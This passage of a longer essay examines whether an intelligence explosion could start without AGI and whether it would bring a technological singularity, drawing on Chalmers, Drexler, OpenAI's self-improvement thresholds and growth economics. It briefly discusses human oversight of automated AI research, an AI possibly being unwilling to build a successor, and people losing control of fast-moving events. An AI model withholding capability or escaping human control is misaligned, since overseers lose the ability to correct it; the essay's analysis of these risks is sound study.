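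### What the power to stop implies

AGI does not make a singularity inevitable if people or machines can stop the process. Even if better AI always leads to proportionately better AI design, a lasting worldwide ban could leave that ability unused.

Chalmers's conclusion can still be true after a successful ban, because he claims only that superintelligence will follow "absent defeaters". He could argue that it would have followed without the ban, while Thorstad could argue that progress would have faded anyway. A short pause would not count against Chalmers's timing either, since he allows decades for each step.

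If an AI produced no better successor, it could also be hard to tell whether it was unable or unwilling to make one. Only inability would count against Chalmers's argument.

The likelihood of an intelligence explosion depends on what people and machines would choose to do, as well as on the technology. Those choices may depend on forecasts, since a government that expects an explosion might try to prevent it or hurry to achieve it before others do.

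## Whether an intelligence explosion could happen without AGI

A government that wants to prevent an intelligence explosion needs to know whether a machine less general than AGI could start one. If so, the government could not rely on the arrival of AGI as a warning, because the explosion might be well under way before anyone agreed that AGI existed.

A superintelligence outperforms people in virtually all domains, so it also meets any ordinary definition of AGI. An explosion that ends in superintelligence must therefore produce AGI, but it does not have to start with AGI.

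### Starting below the human level

Chalmers says that a system far less intelligent than a person could start a process leading to superintelligence, as long as it could improve itself or design a better successor, and each successor could do the same. Yudkowsky called a program built for this purpose a "seed AI". It would have to understand its own design well enough to improve it, but it could acquire most other abilities later.

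Chalmers gives one theoretical example, the "Gödel machine" that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. This program would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help it reach its goal. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote, and he saw large practical obstacles. Proof is a demanding standard, since AI researchers usually learn whether a new training method works by trying it.

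Evolution is a looser example. Animals much less intelligent than people had human descendants, but they did not design their offspring, and Chalmers has a more direct kind of creation in mind. Humanity is the clearest case he can find of a system able to start the process, and he thinks it is "not obvious" that anything less intelligent could do it.

His doubt is reasonable for a machine that is weak at everything, since developing today's AI took thousands of highly skilled people. A machine that is weak overall but excellent at AI research is a much better candidate for starting an intelligence explosion.

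### Narrow skill and broad ability

Cunningham and colleagues model this case by splitting AI capability in two. Narrow capability, C₁, helps to improve algorithms. Broad capability, C₂, is what the rest of the economy can use. With A again standing for the efficiency of algorithms, progress in algorithms accelerates without more human labour or computing power if

ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(A→C₁) × ε(C₁→Ȧ) > 1

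Broad capability does not appear in this condition. An AI that could not run a corner shop could still meet it.

Broad capability might speed up as well, but only if better algorithms keep helping it. Let *s* be the percentage change in ε(A→C₂), the response of broad capability to better algorithms, for each 1% rise in A. Growth in broad capability accelerates if

ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(A→C₁) × ε(C₁→Ȧ) + *s* > 1

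Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.12 and *s* is −0.2. The algorithms meet their condition, but broad capability does not, because its total is 0.92. By the time the algorithms are a thousand times as efficient, their percentage growth rate is 2.3 times what it was at the start, while that of broad capability has fallen by about 42%.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest how *s* could become negative. Ordinary increases in training might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, a kind of task computers already do well, but might not be enough in other practical fields, where useful data are scarcer. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they admit that their clean division is a strong simplification. Mathematics and most programming would probably speed up along with AI research, because a computer can check the answers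 there too.

If broad capability never caught up, the world would have AI systems that were extremely efficient researchers but still poor at much of what people do. That would not be an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense.

Even within AI research, a narrow system may help with some tasks and not others, so a burst of growth could stall unless AI started to improve the other tasks too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help less with finding a better architecture, the basic design of a neural network, because testing one takes a lot of resources.

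A lasting explosion may therefore require an AI that is good at every important part of AI research. Some of those parts seem to need abilities associated with general intelligence, such as learning from experience and making judgments from limited evidence. If they do, a machine that could do all the research alone would be close to AGI, and AGI and fully automated AI research would arrive at about the same time.

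By Burtsev's reasoning, feedback can become self-sustaining while people still do much of the research. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin with a narrow AI and human researchers who supply the judgement it lacks. This seems the most plausible way for one to start before AGI, although the researchers would limit its speed until AI could replace them.

### Whether research skill would carry over

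For the explosion to reach superintelligence, skill at AI research would have to lead to other abilities. It might not, and Chalmers calls this possibility a correlation obstacle. In people, different mental abilities tend to go together, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. A person who could redesign a neural network could probably also plan a journey. Chalmers warns that the same correlations may not hold in machines, so an AI might have the first skill without the second.

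The AI researcher could lack these abilities and still build systems that had them, just as an unhappy designer could build happy systems in Chalmers's example. Chalmers adds that the link has to hold for only one type of system. If most designs produced brilliant programmers with no common sense, but one produced brilliant programmers with plenty of it, developers could choose that design.

An AI researcher could probably build such systems more easily in fields where the systems' answers can be checked quickly. Scientific progress would be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry, which researchers can partly do by simulation, alongside slow progress in messier fields. Testing a medicine designed by such a system would still mean waiting for trials in patients.

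**Persuasion** might improve sooner. A company with millions of users can see within minutes which of two messages sold more subscriptions, so its AI could learn from many attempts. It is much harder to measure whether a message permanently changed someone's political views.

**Practical judgement** would probably be slowest. If an AI advised a city to merge two hospitals, the results might take five years to appear, and nobody would see what would have happened without it. Historical records would help, but every case differs in ways the records leave out.

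All three fields would be easier for a machine that learned well from a few examples. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, might discover algorithms that need far less data and keep learning during use. Narrow progress could then quickly become broad. AI researchers look for better learning algorithms, so the correlation obstacle looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier. But Cunningham and colleagues also suspect that AI agents may be worse at major breakthroughs of this kind than at small, measurable improvements, in which case the delay could be long.

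### Drexler's services

The usual picture of an explosion has a single machine at its centre, which redesigns itself again and again. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that this machine is unnecessary. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI research and development consists of many tasks, and developers can automate them with specialised tools.
2. Better tools speed up the development of AI, including the next set of tools.
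3. None of this requires an agent that has broad goals of its own or that modifies itself.
4. The most direct path to an intelligence explosion therefore does not pass through an AGI agent.

One service could propose experiments, another write the code, a third prepare training data and a fourth check the results, with none able to do the others' jobs. The code-writing service could produce a better version of the data service, whose data would then help train a better code-writing service. This improvement would be recursive even though no service improves itself.

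Drexler adds that any technique that would let an agent improve itself would be useful to ordinary developers first. A strongly self-modifying agent would therefore enter a world that already had AI services of comparable ability. It would be unlikely to suddenly surpass everyone else, provided developers had not kept the technique secret.

He also thinks that people could oversee this research without slowing it down, by guiding and monitoring it from outside instead of taking part in every step. That is optimistic, because guiding research takes time if its results are hard to understand.

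AI has become less specialised than this picture suggests. Laboratories now train large general models and give them many jobs, so the same Claude model can write Anthropic's code and answer a customer's question about gardening. But the way laboratories use these models is closer to Drexler's description, with many copies working on separate tasks, other programs testing their output, and people deciding what to build.

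Whether Drexler's system would count as AGI depends on whether its many services are treated as a single machine. He calls the system "comprehensive AI services", and it eventually includes a service that develops new services for whatever people need. Together, these services could match a typical person at most cognitive tasks, which would satisfy any definition of AGI based only on what a system can do. His subtitle describes them as "general intelligence". His argument therefore shows that an explosion may not need a general *agent*. But AI research requires only some of these services, so the explosion could begin before the collection was broad enough to be AGI under any definition.

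### Routes through human minds

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed three ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence besides building an intelligent computer. A large computer network and its users might together "wake up" as a superhuman mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

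Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than creating AI from nothing. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. AI has since advanced much faster than brain implants or genetic enhancement. His idea of combining people and computers has progressed further than either, and a laboratory whose staff work through AI assistants all day is a mild version of it.

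Chalmers considers drugs, surgery, genetics, education and computer implants as ways to enhance human intelligence. People with enhanced brains might discover further enhancements that the rest of us could not, creating a feedback loop like the one in AI. He counts a sufficiently intelligent brain with computer components as AI+, so by his definition, enhancing humans may still produce artificial intelligence.

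Biology would make the loop slow. If each generation of genetically enhanced researchers were 10% more intelligent than the last and took 25 years to grow up and qualify, intelligence would take more than 1,200 years to rise a hundredfold. Implants for adults would avoid the wait for each generation, but surgeons would still have to test each version in patients. Chalmers also expects the brain's speed and structure to set limits, so he thinks enhancement could at best be the first stage of an explosion, before people replaced the biological parts or designed entirely new systems.

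### What the laboratories watch for

AI companies have to decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to develop without better safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats AI self-improvement as one of three areas of serious risk, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. It defines two thresholds for self-improvement without mentioning AGI in either.

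A model reaches the **High** threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The **Critical** threshold is fully automated AI research, shown either by an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or by generations of progress taking a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would have to take only about four weeks. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

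An earlier version of the framework combined self-improvement with a model's ability to act and survive on its own in a category called "Model Autonomy". OpenAI separated them because a rapid acceleration that is hard to track would be dangerous in itself. This fits Drexler's argument, since tools with no independence could also cause such an acceleration. However, OpenAI defines the threshold by what a single model can do. A collection of specialised services might produce the same fivefold acceleration even if none of them clearly met the definition.

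A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the speed test would come too late. At five times the old pace, seven months would bring almost three years of progress. The post adds that OpenAI never defines "generational improvement" or "several months", and that Anthropic used a twofold acceleration as its own threshold. By METR's estimate, Anthropic is already close to that. The objection about delay is strong, though the other test, a superhuman research agent, might give an earlier warning. The post proposes halting development once an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. That would be easier to measure, but an AI might handle two-month tasks on a benchmark and still struggle with real AI research.

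In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that none of its three models reached High for self-improvement. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* announced OpenAI's first Critical rating for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that met the High threshold for self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra therefore had not met that threshold.

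| Model | Released in 2026 | AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Below High | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | High | Critical |

OpenAI made these judgements about its own products, but they suggest that a model's skill at hacking is a poor guide to how much it speeds up AI research. They also show that a Critical rating might delay the company very little. The 2025 framework requires the same halt for cybersecurity, yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra once it had strengthened its protections.

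The label "AGI" was an even poorer guide. Brockman thought GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, though days before its launch Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. By Brockman's standard, AGI had arrived with a model that OpenAI did not consider equal to giving each of its staff a good research assistant. Its successor reached that level two months later, but OpenAI has yet to rate any released model Critical for self-improvement.

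## Whether an intelligence explosion would bring a technological singularity

If a later model reached OpenAI's Critical threshold and an intelligence explosion then led to superintelligence, a technological singularity would require two more steps. The superintelligence would have to produce new technology, and people or machines would have to build and use enough of it to change how everyone lives.

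### The technology explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call a large and lasting rise in the rate of technological progress a "technology explosion". They think AI is likely to bring a century of progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the inventions of 1925 to 2025 all arriving in the decade after 1925. In that scenario, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the Manhattan Project begins.

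Their argument compares two growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In 2025, they estimated that the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has. They calculate how much growth a century in a decade would require from Jones's equation, with λ = 0.75 for duplicated effort and β = 2.4 for how quickly ideas get harder to find across the whole economy:

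1. With research effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.
2. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, jumping to ten times that pace takes about 21.5 times as much research.
3. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so keeping up the pace takes growth in research of 40% a year, or another 29-fold over the decade.
4. Together, 21.5 × 29 makes a rise of about 620-fold, which is a little less than a doubling every year.

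In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI research never becomes self-sustaining, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. At that rate it increases ten-million-fold in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress. If they are right, a technology explosion requires only AI that can replace human researchers, not an intelligence explosion.

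The calculation counts only the thinking in research, although most sciences also need experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times as much thinking. They expect AI to reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into designing the rest. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They estimate that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one.

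A tenfold allowance is enough only if extra thinking can keep making up for missing experiments. Their model treats research as 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between the two. If σ were 0.5, unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold and make progress about 2.5 times as fast. They also report Trammell's suggestion that the benefit of extra researchers might grow only with the logarithm of their number. In that case, ten million times as much research would speed up progress about 13-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they admit that this makes their case less clear. A century of progress in a decade is a serious possibility, but its probability depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has measured for research on this scale.

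### The industrial explosion

New designs change little until someone builds them. At present, adding more machines brings less and less benefit because people have to operate them. If AI and agile robots could do nearly all human work, factories could build more factories, along with the power stations and robots to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion".

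They estimate its speed from how long things take to build now. If automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them work on making more factories, the total grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. At that rate, industry would grow a hundredfold in about 17 years. A shortage of energy need not stop this growth sooner, since they calculate that solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now.

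Robots might multiply faster than factories. A humanoid robot cost about $100,000 in 2025. If one could replace a $50,000-a-year worker and worked almost around the clock, it might do $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months. The first robots might earn that much, but the price of their work would fall as they multiplied. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the general dexterity of 2025's robots to that of an extremely drunk person, so robots would also have to become far more skilful.

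### Weak links

Suppose a house takes ten weeks, five for planning and five for building. If AI makes the planning instant, the house still takes five weeks, and an even better planner would not shorten that.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. When one industry improves quickly, its products become cheap, and people spend a larger share of their money on everything else. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming, the standard example, became so productive that it now accounts for a tiny share of American output. Growth then depends on the "weak links", the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

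The improvement in computers was an earlier test of this idea. A desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year as computers improved.

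Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if some of the economy's work became infinitely productive while the rest stayed the same. If that work accounts for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one kind of work can make up for another. They prefer a value of 0.3.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
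|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid labour, one third of the economy | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The second row is their rough picture of AI that does all the work people do at a computer. With σ at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. That figure is probably too low, because the formula holds the amount of labour in other jobs fixed. If the people AI replaced moved into those jobs and doubled the labour there, output would rise by nearly half in the same model. Even that would be a large one-off gain rather than an explosion.

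Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that keeps automating tasks. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The slower simulation continues past trends, so it is a poor guide to a world with superintelligence, which could take over all the thinking almost at once. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) similarly criticizes Jones's scenarios. It predicts that automation will come sooner and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040.

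What happens after superintelligence depends mainly on physical work. Aghion and colleagues model a superintelligence whose thinking ability has gone to infinity. Output also goes to infinity if the superintelligence can keep inventing ways to make physical work more productive, but not if physical productivity has a ceiling. They accept that growth could still accelerate below such a ceiling if machines could do all the remaining tasks cheaply. An industrial explosion would be an example.

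The economists and MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore disagree mainly about whether some essential jobs will always need people, and less about how economies work. Jones and Tonetti suggest running a kindergarten, rewiring an old building and comforting a confused patient at night as examples. Robots might learn to do the wiring, but people might always want a human for the other two. Measured economic growth could then stay modest while factories and power stations multiplied. The world would still clearly have changed, so slow GDP growth would not rule out a singularity.

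### Tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) searched economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. He defined an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. In his model, the main question is how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour and materials, which is another version of the question about σ.

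If a singularity were near, productivity growth should be speeding up, and owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income as machines replaced workers. Nordhaus tested for such signs in two versions of a study and concluded both times that a singularity was not near. In the first version, two of seven tests met the conditions for a singularity, according to Futurism. The version published in 2021 used six tests. Productivity growth was slowing, and the trends that did point towards a singularity would take a century or more to reach it, as the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* explains.

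Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six indicators and drops two that are hard to measure. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, because that ratio might fall in an explosion if each machine produced more. These were the results for its 12 indicators on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
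|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in overall productivity and in energy use; two measures of how far machines can produce goods without labour |

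No indicator pointed the other way, but the lab saw "no decisive evidence". An indicator counts as strong if it exceeds 95% of the values predicted by a model of its past behaviour, and as mild if it exceeds between 80% and 95% of them. The 12 indicators produced two strong results and four mild ones, compared with an average of fewer than one strong and about two mild if nothing unusual were happening. However, several of the indicators tend to move together, and both strong results continue rises that began before today's AI existed. The lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence.

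These tests would also give little warning, because they measure effects on the whole economy, and a superintelligence that had existed for a month would hardly show up in them. Their results are good evidence that no economic singularity had begun by the summer of 2026, but weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would cause one.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, its development into products, and its spread among users. For example, large language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. People who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters, and deeper changes in how people use software come later.

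Each stage has its own pace. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. In such fields, use can lag decades behind what the technology can do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think no level of ability will have sudden effects, and so they deny that AGI is a milestone.

They call their essay a worldview and do not try to answer every argument for superintelligence. They regard superintelligence, as usually conceptualized, as incoherent, so they don't ask what would happen if it arrived. Part of their argument would still apply if it did, because a more intelligent adviser doesn't make a hospital's committees meet more often. They also distinguish an AI's capabilities from its power, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. If people kept control of what AI was allowed to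 do, even a very capable system could change the world only as fast as they let it.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects to the label "normal technology". On its reading, Narayanan expects something very like AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of what they do. If so, "normal" is a strange word for it, even if no one builds a superintelligence.

Adoption does not always take decades. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code in little over a year. A programmer can start using a new tool the same day, without a regulator's approval. Adoption is slow where many people have to agree to it, so slow adoption should delay changes in medicine much more than in software.

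MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that competition would overcome slow regulation. If one country waived its building permits and let industry double every two or three years, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and others would have to follow or fall behind. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* complains that people use "competitive pressures" to dismiss the court cases, compliance rules and old computer systems that slow adoption. That complaint is fair for the next few years, but the argument from competition seems stronger over a longer period. To hold back an industrial explosion, delays would have to persist in nearly every powerful country, and armed forces would have an obvious reason to avoid them.

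### A series of changes, and their limits

Genewein and colleagues treat "normal technology" as one possible outcome. They also suggest a series of transformations instead of one large step. The bottlenecks imply a rough order, with mathematics and software changing first, then fields that can rely on simulation, and later medicine, construction and government.

Some of these changes would not need superintelligence. If computing costs keep falling as they have, Genewein and colleagues expect "cognitive industrialization", in which the thinking today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity, as machines made cloth cheap. This could happen even if the best AI stopped improving now.

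They also warn that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. They see no guarantee that it could cure ageing, rearrange matter at will with tiny robots, upload human brains or return the climate to its pre-industrial state. It would face several kinds of limits, and more intelligence would help much more with some than with others.

Laws of nature are the firmest limits on technological progress. Aghion and colleagues point out that thermodynamics limits how much of a power station's heat can become electricity, no matter who designs the station. A superintelligence could switch to solar panels, but those have physical limits too.

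The time that experiments take is a less rigid limit. If the only way to learn whether a drug prevents dementia is to follow patients for 20 years, a superintelligence has to wait 20 years too. But it might discover a chemical in the blood that predicts the result after six months. Nobody knows how many slow experiments have such a shortcut.

The last kind of limit is consent. A superintelligence could design a better city within a day, but the people living in the old one might refuse to move, and they could keep refusing for as long as they stayed in control.

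### Unpredictability without fast growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the economists all disagree about speed. In Vinge's singularity, minds greater than ours make the future impossible to foresee, and that does not require fast growth.

Growth can be very fast and still predictable. If the number of solar-panel factories doubled every two and a half years for 15 years, there would be 64 times as many at the end, and anyone could have worked that out at the start.

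The future can also be unpredictable while growth is slow. If robots never became skilful and the economy kept growing at 2% a year, but every government took its advice from a superintelligence, the next decade's alliances, laws and weapons might depend on ideas that no person had ever considered. An economist could then forecast national income accurately but be unable to predict which countries would be at war.

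Weak links could even make such a world more dangerous. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a chain breaks if any one link fails. An AI superhuman only at software might add little to growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

People also have to be able to steer events, and speed affects whether they can. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. If technology sped up tenfold while people kept thinking, voting and negotiating at their usual pace, they could lose control of events even if they had plenty of information about them.

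Unpredictability is a matter of degree, since nobody in 1925 foresaw the world of 2025 either. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use him as an early example of a pattern they find throughout this debate, in which much of what people attribute to technical knowledge comes from their beliefs about history. They have a point, though some of the disagreement is about measurable facts, such as how well robots can do the remaining jobs.

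An intelligence explosion would shorten the period over which forecasts are useful. If progress became ten times as fast, a forecaster who can now see 20 years ahead might see only two. If Vinge is right, forecasting would become harder still, because superhuman minds would be making some of the decisions. Forecasters could still rule out anything physically impossible, such as a power station that broke the laws of thermodynamics, but that would tell people very little about how they were going to live.
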